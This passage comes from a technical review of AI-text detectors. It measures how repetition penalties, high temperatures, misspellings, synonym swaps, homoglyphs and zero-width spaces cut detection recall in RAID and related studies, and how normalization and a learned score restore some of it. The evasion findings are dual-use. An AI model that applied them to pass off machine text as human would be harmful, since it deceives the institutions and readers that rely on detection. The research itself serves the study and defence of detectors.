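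With a repetition penalty of 1.2, a repeated token's logit of 20 drops by 3.33. If the only other likely token has a logit of 16 and isn't penalized, the repeated token's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.66. The generator then picks the other token about one time in three, although its probability under the scoring model is only 0.02, which is a surprisal of 4 nats.

The size of the logits is also partly arbitrary. Adding 10 to all three logits in the first example doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. But after that change, a penalty of 1.2 cuts the first token's probability to 0.14 instead of 0.46. Hollows tested this on GPT-2 Large with a penalty of 1.3. The penalty lowered the log-likelihood of 200 tokens by 235 nats with the model's logits as released, and by 57 nats after a uniform shift that had no effect on unpenalized output.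 A detector's result for one generator at a penalty of 1.1 is therefore a poor guide to its result for another generator at the same penalty.

Dividing a negative logit by 1.2 brings it closer to zero and makes the token more likely, so common software multiplies negative logits by θ instead. Hollows proposes applying the penalty to log-probabilities, which are never positive and don't depend on the arbitrary shift. This raises a used token's probability to the power θ before rescaling.

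### Damage to grammar

The penalty covers every token already used, including those that grammar requires. After a few sentences, a text has normally used "the", "of", the comma and the full stop. The penalty then makes them less likely relative to words that haven't occurred yet, even where the next sentence needs them. *Parameters*, the documentation for OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, warns that too high a value often produces run-on sentences that "lack small words". In vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, the penalty also covers tokens in the prompt, so it can affect even the first sentence.

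Hollows measured the damage a repetition penalty does to JSON, a data format in which a missing bracket or comma makes the output invalid. A model asked to fill in 200 real-world JSON templates produced valid output 97% of the time without a penalty, 95.5% with a penalty of 1.1, and 23% with a penalty of 1.3. Prose has looser rules, so these rates don't carry over, but it also relies on repeated tokens, such as punctuation and function words.

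Such errors raise the text's surprisal. The scoring model gives a high probability to the "the" that the generator skipped, so the word in its place is surprising, and the odd context may make the next words harder to predict too. Errors added after generation also raise surprisal, but here the generator itself makes them.

### Tests across 37 generation settings

The most detailed evidence comes from *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025). For each of 2,000 human texts from RAID, they had the base version of Llama-3.2-3B write 37 counterparts using RAID's prompts. One used plain sampling from the full list of candidate tokens. The other 36 used six values of each of six adjustments, including temperature, the repetition penalty and ways of cutting off improbable tokens. The paper's formula for the penalty has the exponent 1/θ,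 which would favour tokens already used, but they generated the texts with the standard Hugging Face software, which penalizes their logits.

The test of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT used the generator and its instruction-tuned version as the scoring models. The developers of both detectors recommend matching the scoring models to the generator in this way, so the test favoured the detectors.

The table below shows some of the results. Top-p 0.9 means sampling only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and top-k 1,000 means sampling from the 1,000 most probable tokens. Human text had a mean perplexity of 14.3.

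| Setting | Mean perplexity | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Top-k 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Penalty 1.05 | 107.6 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Penalty 1.10 | 221.7 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Penalty 1.25 | 621.3 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612.5 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
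| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.17 |

The mildest repetition penalty that Dubois and colleagues tried, 1.05, almost completely reversed Binoculars' ranking of human and machine texts. Comparing this result with the one for top-p 0.9 exaggerates the penalty's effect, though. They changed one setting at a time, so the penalized texts were sampled from the full list of candidate tokens, without the cut-off that top-p applies. Plain sampling from the full list already gave a mean perplexity of 38, well above the human figure, and Binoculars was already much weaker at top-k 1,000, which cuts off very little. The penalty made this difficult case much worse. The perplexities are also rough, because a few garbled texts can dominate a mean.

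Temperatures above 1 have a similar effect because they flatten the probabilities. The generator then picks improbable tokens more often, whether or not the text has already used them. Su and colleagues found that scores based on log-likelihood and log rank improved as the temperature fell, until they separated human and machine text almost perfectly.

A human reader would easily spot some of this text. In a sample from Dubois and colleagues, an abstract on image segmentation generated at a temperature of 1.2 becomes gibberish within a few lines. The sample generated with a repetition penalty of 1.05 reads much more like a real abstract, although it contains the invented word "constraintigraph" and its final sentence makes little sense.

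Classifiers can learn to detect penalized text if they are trained on examples of it. Dubois and colleagues trained one on texts generated at temperatures below 1, and its accuracy was only 68% when the machine texts had a repetition penalty. Training on a mixture of all the settings raised this to 98%. But average accuracy across the settings fell to 72% when the researchers replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source.

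### Entropy and disagreement between the models

High perplexity alone shouldn't cause Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT to fail, since both take context into account. Dubois and colleagues looked for other explanations by correlating each detector's AUROC with properties of the text across the settings. A correlation of −1 would mean AUROC falls in a straight line as the property increases.

| Property | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
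|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the main model's predictions | −0.91 | −0.94 |
| Disagreement between the two models (KL divergence) | −0.85 | −0.90 |
| Perplexity | −0.46 | −0.61 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the candidates. KL divergence measures how far one model's probabilities are from another's. Both predict failure better than perplexity does in this table, but much of the gap arises because the table's correlations measure how well the data fit a straight line, and perplexities in the thousands don't fit one. When Dubois and colleagues compared only the rank order of the settings, perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with each detector's AUROC, almost as strong as entropy's.

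They conclude that the detectors treat disagreement between the two models as a sign of human text. The Binoculars formula suggests the opposite, because disagreement increases the cross-entropy between the models, which is the formula's denominator, and so lowers the score towards "machine". The disagreement is more likely a side effect of the penalty, which forces odd choices that lead to unfamiliar contexts where both models are uncertain and their predictions differ. The expected surprisal rises in these contexts, but the penalty keeps selecting tokens whose surprisal is even higher.

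Dubois and colleagues also tried to repair the detectors by replacing the main model's probabilities with an average over all 37 settings. Most AUROCs improved slightly, but at a penalty of 1.05, Binoculars rose only from 0.07 to 0.10 and Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.44 to 0.42.

### Results from RAID

RAID uses a repetition penalty of 1.2, as Keskar and colleagues suggested. For some groups of models, the loss is larger than the maximum of 38 points that Dugan and colleagues report. The table shows recall for RAID's open models at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, without and with the penalty.

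| Models and decoding | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, greedy | 99.9% → 86.6% | 98.6% → 74.5% |
| Chat models, sampling | 99.7% → 60.6% | 96.2% → 40.5% |
| Base models, greedy | 99.9% → 62.3% | 97.8% → 56.1% |
| Base models, sampling | 72.4% → 0.6% | 79.7% → 0.6% |

Detectors did worst on text from a base model with full sampling and a repetition penalty, the same combination that Dubois and colleagues tested. They did better on text from chat models, which are what most people use, so the near-total failures occurred with an unusual way of generating text. But Binoculars still missed about two in five penalized texts that chat models generated with sampling.

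Trained classifiers lost accuracy too. On the base models with sampling, the commercial detector Originality.ai fell from 89.0% to 51.2%.

A recall of 0.6% means that penalized text was flagged less often than human text, which the same threshold flags 5% of the time. Detectors that had only lost their signal would have flagged about 5% of both. The lower rate fits the reversed order in the later experiments, although recall at a single threshold doesn't show how the rest of the scores are distributed.

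### Reversed scores and a second threshold

At a penalty of 1.05, Binoculars still separates human and machine text well, but in the wrong direction, scoring the machine text as more human in 93% of pairs. Dubois and colleagues point out that a second threshold could fix this by flagging texts with abnormally high scores as well as low ones, but they did not test the idea.

The same remedy would do little for Fast-DetectGPT at a repetition penalty of 1.05. The human and machine scores overlap almost entirely, so reversing its AUROC of 0.44 gives 0.56, barely above chance. A second threshold could help more at a temperature of 1.3, where its AUROC is 0.17.

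A good reversed AUROC doesn't guarantee good recall at a low FPR. If human and machine scores both followed normal distributions with the same spread, a second Binoculars threshold with an FPR of 1% would catch about 40% of the machine texts generated with a penalty of 1.05, and about 74% of those generated with a penalty of 1.10. The real figures depend on how many human texts have extreme scores.

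False positives from the two thresholds also add up. An institution that tolerates an FPR of 1% might allow 0.5% at each threshold, but the lower threshold then has to be stricter, so the detector misses more ordinary machine text. In the same calculation, halving the FPR allowed at the upper threshold reduces recall there from 40% to 31% at a repetition penalty of 1.05.

A second, upper threshold would flag human writers with unusually surprising prose, who are currently the least likely to be falsely accused. They might include experimental poets, people who write in dialect and people who make many spelling mistakes. Some texts score high for reasons unrelated to style. La Cava and Tagarelli attribute outlying perplexities to very short texts and to anomalies in how text is split into tokens. An upper threshold set on well-edited prose could have a much higher FPR for all these groups,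 so it would need its own calibration on unusual human writing.

A high score together with abnormally little word repetition is better evidence of a repetition penalty than a high score alone. In the human texts that Dubois and colleagues used, two words picked at random were the same 0.66% of the time. In machine text, the rate fell to 0.31% at a penalty of 1.05 and 0.13% at 1.10, because the penalty discourages even the most common words. A person who spells badly still repeats "and" and "the" at roughly the normal rate. However, a glossary or a list of names could also combine a high score with little repetition.

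### Which services offer these settings

Penalties and high temperatures were once standard options, but several leading developers now restrict them. *LZ Penalty* (2025) reports that recent frontier chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty, even for greedy decoding. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 5 changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Moonshot AI has fixed the temperature, top-p and presence penalty for its model Kimi K2.6, although users could change the presence penalty on earlier Kimi models. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

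Other services still offer these settings. Cohere's *Advanced Generation Parameters* lists frequency and presence penalties. OpenRouter accepts repetition penalties and temperatures up to 2 if the chosen model supports them.

People who run an open model on their own computer can usually set a repetition penalty. Hollows found the same one in 15 programs for running models, including Ollama, which turns it on by default at 1.1. Some users therefore apply the penalty without knowing it, and penalized text can come from people who aren't trying to avoid detection. Nobody has shown that Ollama's default output defeats detectors as thoroughly as the texts in these experiments. Detectors did worst on text from base models that sampled from the full list of candidate tokens, and using a chat model or cutting off improbable tokens would probably reduce the effect.

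## Spelling and grammar errors in machine text

When somebody introduces errors into a machine text by retyping or editing it, the text looks more human to a detector, much as it does with a repetition penalty. The size of the effect depends largely on how many words are wrong, which explains much of the disagreement between published tests.

### How one error affects the tokens around it

Suppose the example sentence from the first section, "The committee will publish its report on Friday", contains the misspelling "publsih". The scoring model's vocabulary has one token for "publish" but none for "publsih", so the misspelt word splits into "pub", "ls" and "ih". This table again uses invented probabilities.

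| Word | Surprisal in the correct sentence | Surprisal after the misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| publish / publsih | 3.22 | 7.60 + 8.52 + 1.20 = 17.32 |
| its | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| report | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| on | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The piece "pub" is improbable because the word normally appears as a single token, and "ls" is even less probable, with a rank in the thousands. After these two, "ih" is fairly likely. The probability of "its" then halves because the verb before it is only partly recognizable to the model. The model's predictions are back to normal by "on". The mean surprisal of the sentence rises from 2.39 to 3.41. The misspelt word accounts for 14.1 of the 15.0 added nats, and the two words after it account for the rest.

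Some misspellings don't split into several tokens. In a film review that Dugan and colleagues print as an example from RAID, one "great" has become "grat" and another "grate". "Grate" is a correctly spelt word, so only the context makes it improbable. A misspelling that recurs should also become more probable each time, because induction heads can copy it from its first occurrence.

Leaving out a small word raises mean surprisal in two ways. First, dropping "its" from the example sentence removes a token with a surprisal of only 0.69, which raises the mean from 2.39 to 2.63. Second, "report" becomes less likely because it now directly follows "publish". If its probability falls from 0.25 to 0.01, the mean rises to 3.09.

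### Three errors in 100 tokens

In a longer text, the correct tokens dilute the errors. Suppose 100 tokens each have a surprisal of 2 nats and a rank of 5, and three of them then become errors, each with a surprisal of 10 nats and a rank of 5,000. For simplicity, each error is one token and doesn't change the surprisal or rank of its neighbours.

| Score | No errors | Three errors | Errors' share of the new total |
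|---|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | 2.00 | 2.24 | 13% |
| Mean log rank | 1.61 | 1.82 | 14% |
| Mean rank | 5 | 155 | 97% |

Errors distort averages of raw rank the most because a rank can be as large as the vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of tokens. The three errors contribute 15,000 to a sum of 15,485, so the other 97 tokens hardly affect the score. Taking logarithms reduces a rank of 5,000 to 8.5. Each error then scores about five times as high as an ordinary token in this text, instead of a thousand times as high. Surprisal is already a logarithm, but the three errors still supply an eighth of the total, so some newer scores limit how much any one token can contribute.

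Mean rank does badly even on text without added errors, because a single rare name can dominate the average. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Stumbling Blocks*, measured an AUROC of 0.68 for mean rank on unedited news articles, compared with 0.87 for mean log rank.

LRR barely changes in this example, from 1.24 to 1.23, because the chosen numbers happen to make its numerator and denominator grow by nearly the same proportion. In real machine text, many tokens rank first and add nothing to the denominator, so LRR starts higher and an error lowers it more, as "horseback" did in the first section.

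Scores that adjust for context only partly protect against such errors. The denominator of the Binoculars score is a cross-entropy that depends, at each position, only on the preceding tokens. An error therefore adds its full surprisal to the numerator without changing the denominator at that position. The error also disrupts the context for later tokens, but this affects the score less because it raises both the numerator and the denominator. If the 100 tokens have a mean cross-entropy of 2.5, the three errors raise the score from 0.80 to 0.90. The detector still flags the text, because 0.90 is just below the published threshold of 0.901. A fourth error would raise the score to 0.93, and the detector would miss the text.

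Fast-DetectGPT has the same weakness. If the log-probabilities have a variance of 4 per token, as in the earlier example of repetition, the standard deviation for 100 tokens is 20. Errors that reduce the log-likelihood by 24 nats then lower the score by 1.2. A text with a score of 3, which is typical for machine text, would fall to 1.8.

### What each edit cost in RAID

Dugan and colleagues tested three kinds of visible error and one kind of word substitution:

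- **Misspellings.** They drew up a list of commonly misspelt words and misspelt a fifth of the listed words that occurred in each text, choosing those that GPT-2 had found most predictable.
- **Missing articles.** They deleted half of all instances of "a", "an" and "the".
- **Wrong capitals.** They switched the case of the first letter in 5% of tokens.
- **Synonym swaps.** The language model BERT proposed replacements for each token. The team kept those with the same part of speech and a similar meaning, and made the most probable swaps, up to half as many as the text had tokens.

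These rates don't show how much of the text changed, because few words are on the misspelling list and many tokens have no suitable synonym. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) measured the share of changed words in 2,160 RAID documents. Their method compares words position by position, so it counts every word after a deleted article as changed. The table instead uses an estimate for articles, which make up about 8% or 9% of words in ordinary English prose. The last three columns give recall at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, followed by the change in percentage points after each edit.

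| Edit | Words changed | GLTR | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.6% | 73.6% | 79.6% |
| Misspellings | 1.0% | −2.8 | −2.9 | −1.6 |
| Missing articles | about 4% | −10.5 | −8.9 | −5.3 |
| Wrong capitals | 4.7% | −14.5 | −13.2 | −5.8 |
| Synonym swaps | 20.9% | −31.4 | −39.6 | −36.1 |

Dugan and colleagues misspelt a few scattered words, choosing those where a misspelling should raise surprisal most, but this did little harm to detection. Replacing correctly spelt words with less expected ones, most of which a spellchecker would accept, did far more harm.

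The comparison is uneven, however, because the synonym swaps changed about 20 times as many words as the misspellings. For each 1% of words changed, GLTR lost 2.8 points to misspellings and 1.5 to synonyms, Fast-DetectGPT lost 2.9 and 1.9, and Binoculars lost 1.6 and 1.7. By this rough measure, a misspelling harms GLTR and Fast-DetectGPT at least as much as a synonym does, and harms Binoculars about as much. Losses may not grow in proportion to the number of edits, so we can't use these figures to predict the effect of misspelling a fifth of all words. But they suggest that the misspellings were harmless mainly because they were rare.

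Frequent synonym swaps can raise the mean more than rare misspellings, even if each swap adds less. For example, a misspelling that adds 8 nats to one word in 100 would raise the mean by 0.08, while synonyms that add only 2 nats each but replace 21 words in 100 would raise it by 0.42. Such swaps especially affect machine text because the scoring model tends to rank the original words among the most probable, so almost any replacement is less probable.

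Changing many words does not always help text evade detection. RAID also includes paraphrases by another language model, which altered 96% of word positions by Shill and Nandi's count. Binoculars' recall on these paraphrases was 80.3%, slightly higher than on the originals, though GLTR's fell by 15.4 points. A paraphrasing model chooses words that are probable in their new context, whereas the synonym procedure replaces individual words in sentences that a generator had built around the original ones.

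Some of the replacements are also not really synonyms. Shill and Nandi call the swaps meaning-preserving because the edited texts score 0.92 on a measure of similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. In RAID's sample review, though, "Bringing back Vin Diesel" became "Taking down Vin Diesel", and the actor Paul Walker became Scott Davis. A human reader would notice some of these changes, even though they barely lower the similarity score.

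Trained classifiers responded differently. Originality.ai's recall fell by 6.4 points on texts with misspellings and 13.6 points on texts with missing articles, but rose from 85.0% to 96.5% on texts with synonym swaps. A classifier trained on GPT-2's output also improved on the synonym swaps. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the synonyms, which BERT supplied, made the texts more like such classifiers' training data.

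### Results at stricter thresholds

Shill and Nandi repeated the test at an FPR of 1%, with 720 machine texts from RAID. The table shows recall for two versions of Fast-DetectGPT with different scoring models, and for three other scores.

| Detector | Unedited | Misspellings | Missing articles | Wrong capitals | Synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 72% | 67% | 67% | 30% |
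| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-Neo 2.7B | 69% | 65% | 57% | 52% | 22% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-2 | 38% | 33% | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| Mean log rank | 23% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Mean log-likelihood | 21% | 19% | 17% | 16% | 9% |

The pattern from RAID holds. Misspellings lowered each detector's detection rate by at most five points, while synonym swaps removed more than half of its detections. The effect of errors also depends on the scoring model. Omitting articles removed about a sixth of Fast-DetectGPT's detections with GPT-Neo, but nearly half with the much smaller GPT-2. A weaker model's predictions may take longer to recover after an error, although recall with GPT-2 was also much lower to begin with.

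*NormDetect* uses an even stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, Binoculars detected 75.5% of unedited machine texts but only 14.5% of those with synonym swaps. Each figure comes from about 50 texts, and the two groups contain different documents, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

In the same experiments, many misspelt texts score close to the threshold. The detector proposed in *NormDetect* adjusts the Binoculars score with a small trained model, and it catches 36 machine texts that Binoculars misses. All 36 are within 0.07 of the Binoculars threshold, and their most common edits are misspellings and British spellings. One of them, a Reddit post containing "realy", has a Binoculars score of 0.811, just above the threshold of 0.800. The post's score without the misspelling isn't reported, so the error may not be why Binoculars missed it, but a margin of 0.011 is small enough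 for one error to change the result.

Shill and Nandi also tested detectors on DetectRL, a benchmark with its own methods for editing words and characters. At an FPR of 1%, word edits reduced Binoculars' recall from 73% to 21%, and character edits reduced it to 25%. The recall of mean log-likelihood fell from 42% to zero under both. So although misspellings did limited harm in RAID, other ways of altering the letters in a word can do more.

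*Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) tested three ways of changing individual words and measured the effect on detectors with its own combined score. Under the simplest, Binoculars lost 41% of its score and Fast-DetectGPT 62%, while log-likelihood, log rank, raw rank and LRR lost between 92% and 97%. These percentages aren't comparable with recall, but as in the other tests, detectors that allow for context held up better and LRR had no special protection.

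Most of the machine text in these retests comes from RAID or from models of the same period, such as GPT-3.5 in DetectRL. Few studies have tested how well detectors handle errors in the output of 2026 models.

### A test in which a few typos reversed the scores

Wang and colleagues found much greater damage from typos. They generated news articles with the open model GPT-J and had the detectors score them with the same model, which should have helped. They then added typos in realistic proportions, mostly wrong letters, followed by missing and extra ones, with at most one typo per word. Editing between two and six characters in a text of about 120 tokens pushed most of the likelihood-based detectors below an AUROC of 0.5. With more typos, some approached zero. DetectGPT, the method based on small rewrites, held up better, but one version still fell from 0.85 to 0.27.

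In Shill and Nandi's RAID sample, by contrast, misspellings lowered the AUROC of mean log-likelihood only from 0.75 to 0.74. Error density explains part of the difference. RAID's misspellings changed about one word in 100, while two to six typos in 120 tokens are 1.7 to 5 per 100. If each typo adds 8 nats, six raise mean surprisal by 0.40 nats. The gap between RAID's average human and machine perplexities is equivalent to about 0.32 nats, so six typos could more than close a gap of that size, while one misspelling per 100 tokens would close about a quarter of it.

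The kind of error probably also affects detection. RAID's list consists of common misspellings, which appear many times in a scoring model's training data, so the model may partly predict them. A random typo often produces a string that is absent from the training data, and it is more likely to be split into several improbable tokens.

### Density, length and distance from the threshold

For errors that add a similar amount of surprisal, the effect on the mean follows a simple rule:

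rise in mean surprisal ≈ (number of errors / number of tokens) × extra surprisal per error

Three errors that each add 8 nats raise the average negative log-likelihood per token by 0.24 nats in a 100-token text, but by only 0.024 in a 1,000-token text. If the longer text has errors at the same rate, 30 in all, its average also rises by 0.24. Greater length therefore reduces the effect only when the error rate is lower.

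Detection results are also less predictable for short texts. At an average rate of one error per 50 words, about 36% of 50-word texts would contain no errors and about 8% would contain three or more, so which texts a detector misses depends largely on chance. In a long text, the error rate stays closer to its average, and the ordinary variation between tokens cancels out more fully.

In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found that the scores of neighbouring tokens differ most near the start of a text and then settle down. They point out that most detectors average the token scores, so the noisy early scores affect the verdict. Their follow-up, *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026), derives a limit on the difference between neighbouring scores that tightens as the text goes on, though only for a simplified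 one-layer model. A short text consists largely of this unstable opening. Even without added errors, shortening texts to 50 words cut Fast-DetectGPT's recall from 72% to 32% in Shill and Nandi's test, while Binoculars remained stable.

A rise in mean surprisal changes the verdict only if it moves the text across the detector's threshold. Suppose a detector flags texts with a mean surprisal below 2.2. If three errors raise a text's mean from 2.00 to 2.24, the detector misses it, but a text that rose from 1.50 to 1.74 would still be flagged. A text's starting mean depends largely on which model generated it. In RAID, ChatGPT's mean surprisal is almost one nat below the human average, so the same three errors would close only a quarter of the gap. In Shill and Nandi's test, the difference in Binoculars' AUROC between ChatGPT and MPT with random sampling was three times as large as the drop caused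 by synonym swaps.

A lower FPR requires a threshold closer to the scores of machine texts. At Binoculars' published threshold of 0.901, a machine text that scores 0.80 could gain three of the errors in the worked example and still be flagged. *NormDetect* needed a threshold of about 0.80 to reach an FPR of 0.1% on its human texts, and at that threshold a single error would make the detector miss the same text.

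## Look-alike and invisible characters

Unlike misspellings, some character changes are invisible to readers, because different characters can look identical and others take up no space. The scoring model works from the stored characters, so such a change can alter every probability in a text that looks unchanged.

### How an unseen change splits a word

Computers store each character as a number, called a code point in the Unicode standard. The Latin letter "o" and the Cyrillic letter "о" look the same in most typefaces but have different code points. *Data interference* (2025), a study of look-alike characters in text collections, calls them homoglyphs and notes that fraudsters use them to imitate real web addresses.

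Suppose "committee" in the earlier example sentence has a Cyrillic "o". The mixed-script word has no token of its own, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces, as it did with the misspelling "publsih". The probabilities in this example are again invented.

| Piece | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| о (Cyrillic) | 0.00001 | 11.51 |
| mm | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| ittee | 0.6 | 0.51 |
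| Sum | | 22.84 |

The ordinary word had a surprisal of 5.30. The sentence now has 11 tokens instead of eight, and its mean surprisal rises from 2.39 to 3.33, even if the surprisal of the later words stays the same.

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, found that the tokenizers of all three models they checked broke such words into pieces. They conclude that the weakness comes from subword tokens in general. *NormDetect* calls the effect token shattering. In its sample from RAID, texts with homoglyphs averaged 489 tokens before cleaning and 327 after, and texts with invisible spaces averaged 506 before and 279 after. The characters probably add more tokens than these averages show, because the models read at most 512 tokens of each document.

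### Four character edits in RAID

Dugan and colleagues made RAID's invisible edits much more densely than its visible ones. In the homoglyph condition, they replaced every letter that has a convincing look-alike. In another, they put zero-width spaces, which are invisible, around every visible character. Among the visible edits, they added extra spaces at only a fifth of the gaps between tokens, and they changed capitals as described in the previous section. Both edits also replace familiar tokens, since a vocabulary usually has separate entries for "Friday" and "friday".

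The table shows recall at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%.

| Detector | Unedited | Homoglyphs | Zero-width spaces | Extra spaces | Changed capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 62.6% | 24.3% | 97.2% | 45.8% | 48.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 73.6% | 51.4% | 98.9% | 64.4% | 60.4% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 37.7% | 99.1% | 70.1% | 73.8% |
| Originality.ai | 85.0% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 75.8% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 56.5% |

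Homoglyphs hurt Binoculars' performance more than any other edit in RAID, including synonym swaps. GPTZero's identical results for three of the edits suggest that it cleaned the text before scoring it.

Zero-width spaces had the opposite effect on likelihood-based detectors, which caught almost all the machine text containing them. Dugan and colleagues observed that this edit seemed to make each detector give nearly every text the same label, and left the cause to future work.

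### Why zero-width spaces can make text look machine-written

A text with an invisible character after every letter is so repetitive that the scoring model soon predicts each invisible character with near certainty. Splitting the words this way raises the total surprisal but spreads it over many more tokens.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens with a mean surprisal of 2.5 nats, for a total of 250 nats. Adding a zero-width space after each letter turns it into 900 tokens, made up of 450 letters and 450 zero-width spaces. Even if the letters are harder to predict and their total rises to 375 nats, the zero-width spaces add only 4.5 nats at 0.01 each. The mean falls to 379.5 / 900, or 0.42 nats, which is far below the average for any generator in RAID.

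This happens whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Shill and Nandi applied RAID's edits to human texts too, and kept the threshold that flagged 1% of unedited human writing. With zero-width spaces added, mean log-likelihood flagged 95% of machine texts and 98% of human ones, while Binoculars flagged 80% of machine texts and 62% of human ones. In a test that edits only the machine texts, both results would appear as improvements in recall.

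*NormDetect* reports the reverse for Binoculars, a recall of only 2.0% on machine texts with zero-width spaces. All three studies used RAID texts and the same pair of Falcon models, but their thresholds differ:

| Study | FPR on unedited human text | Recall, unedited | Recall, zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NormDetect* | 0.1% | 75.5% | 2.0% |
| Shill and Nandi | 1% | 74% | 80% |
| Dugan and colleagues | 5% | 79.6% | 99.1% |

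In *NormDetect*, the edited machine texts had a mean Binoculars score of 0.85. This is above the paper's threshold of about 0.80, so the detector missed them, but below Shill and Nandi's threshold of 0.869. The scores apparently cluster so closely that a small change in the threshold reclassifies most of the texts. Neither recall figure means much on its own, because the edit removes most of the difference between human and machine text. Binoculars' AUROC fell from 0.85 on unedited text to 0.65 when both human and machine texts contained zero-width spaces.

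The direction also depends on the scoring model. With GPT-Neo, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the human texts containing zero-width spaces, but with the Falcon pair it flagged 99.9%. The Falcon version was the better detector on unedited text. On human texts with homoglyphs, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 1% using GPT-Neo and 70% using GPT-2. Those two models share a tokenizer, so they split the words the same way, and the difference must come from their predictions.

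### Unicode normalization

Cleaning the text before scoring can reverse these edits. Unicode defines standard procedures for this, called normalization forms. *Data interference* explains them through two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters, such as "é" stored as one code point and "é" stored as "e" plus an accent, should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalents, such as an ordinary "A" and the wide "A" used in East Asian typesetting, have the same basic meaning but may look different. The NFKC form resolves both kinds.

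NFKC doesn't convert a Cyrillic "о" into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested this with a trained classifier. Homoglyphs caused it to miss 41% of machine texts, both before and after NFKC. Adding a table that maps look-alikes to Latin letters reduced the misses to 2%.

*NormDetect* therefore normalizes text in three steps. It maps 37 Cyrillic and Greek letters and seven punctuation marks to their basic Latin forms, applies NFKC, and deletes Unicode's format characters, including the zero-width space. These steps take 0.8 of the 350 milliseconds that the whole detector needs per document.

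Extra spaces need another rule, which reduces each run of spaces to one. With this rule, Shill and Nandi's nine detectors recovered at least 90% of their original recall on texts with extra spaces. Capitals are harder to repair because converting everything to lower case would also remove the correct ones.

### What cleaning repairs

*NormDetect* tested the repair on 600 machine texts from RAID, about 50 for each of the 11 edits and 50 unedited. It used 3,000 human texts to set the threshold for an FPR of 0.1%.

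| Texts | Binoculars' recall | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 4.2% | 56.3% |
| Zero-width spaces | 2.0% | 62.0% |
| Paraphrase | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Synonym swaps | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| All 600 | 41.3% | 50.5% |

On a separate set of 7,521 human texts, Binoculars falsely flagged seven as machine-written both before and after normalization. Recall on the repaired texts is still below the 75.5% for unedited ones, but the two groups contain different documents. Shill and Nandi used the same documents throughout and found that cleaning restored all of Binoculars' original recall on texts with zero-width spaces and 97% of it on texts with homoglyphs.

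Cleaning also protects human writers. In Shill and Nandi's test, it reduced log-likelihood's FPR on texts with zero-width spaces from 98.5% to 1.0%.

Normalization does not help against paraphrases and synonym swaps, which contain only ordinary characters, or against misspellings. After normalization, Binoculars still missed half of the machine texts.

If the detector is a trained classifier, it matters when the text is cleaned. Mady and colleagues found that cleaning the training data turns edited texts into exact copies of the originals, and deduplication then removes them. This eliminated 35% of a RAID sample, including all the examples from which the classifier could have learned about these edits. At an FPR of 1%, a classifier trained on cleaned text caught 11% of raw texts with homoglyphs and 1% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these to 86% and 74%. Training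 on raw text and cleaning each new document before scoring it worked best, catching 97% of both, the same as for unedited text.

### Adding a learned score

*NormDetect* adds a small trained model to the Binoculars score to catch some of the texts that normalization can't help with. The model is a logistic regression fitted on labelled human and machine texts. It uses eight statistics that the scoring models already produce, including the mean surprisal, how much surprisal varies between tokens, and the length of the text. Each of RAID's eight kinds of writing has its own version of the model, because ordinary prose in a recipe differs from that in a forum post.

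The final score is a weighted sum:

s = (1 − κ) × (z − μ_z) / σ_z + κ × (h − μ_h) / σ_h

Here z is 1 minus the normalized Binoculars score, so higher values indicate machine-written text, and h is the trained model's output. Subtracting each one's mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ puts them on the same scale. The weight κ is 0.4, so a difference of one standard deviation in h counts two-thirds as much as the same difference in z. This weight was chosen on the training data from those that kept the FPR at or below 0.5% in every part of it.

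The blend raised recall from 50.5% to 55.5% and missed only six texts that normalized Binoculars had caught. Recall on paraphrases rose from 45.9% to 56.8%. The trained model alone reached only 48.0%, and using one version for all kinds of writing lowered recall by 11 points. The blend also flagged one more human text than normalized Binoculars. With thresholds that gave both the same number of false positives, the gain was 4.0 points.

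### Comparison with other detectors

*NormDetect* compares 17 other detectors under a limit on false positives. For each kind of writing, the upper end of a 95% confidence bound on the false positive rate must be at most 1%. This allows up to four false positives among 1,000 human texts, or one among the 521 film reviews.

The table gives results for some of them. "Character edits" means the 98 machine texts with homoglyphs or zero-width spaces. The last column uses a newer pair of scoring models, Gemma-4-12B and its chat version. The single-model scores use either the raw or the cleaned texts, whichever gave higher recall.

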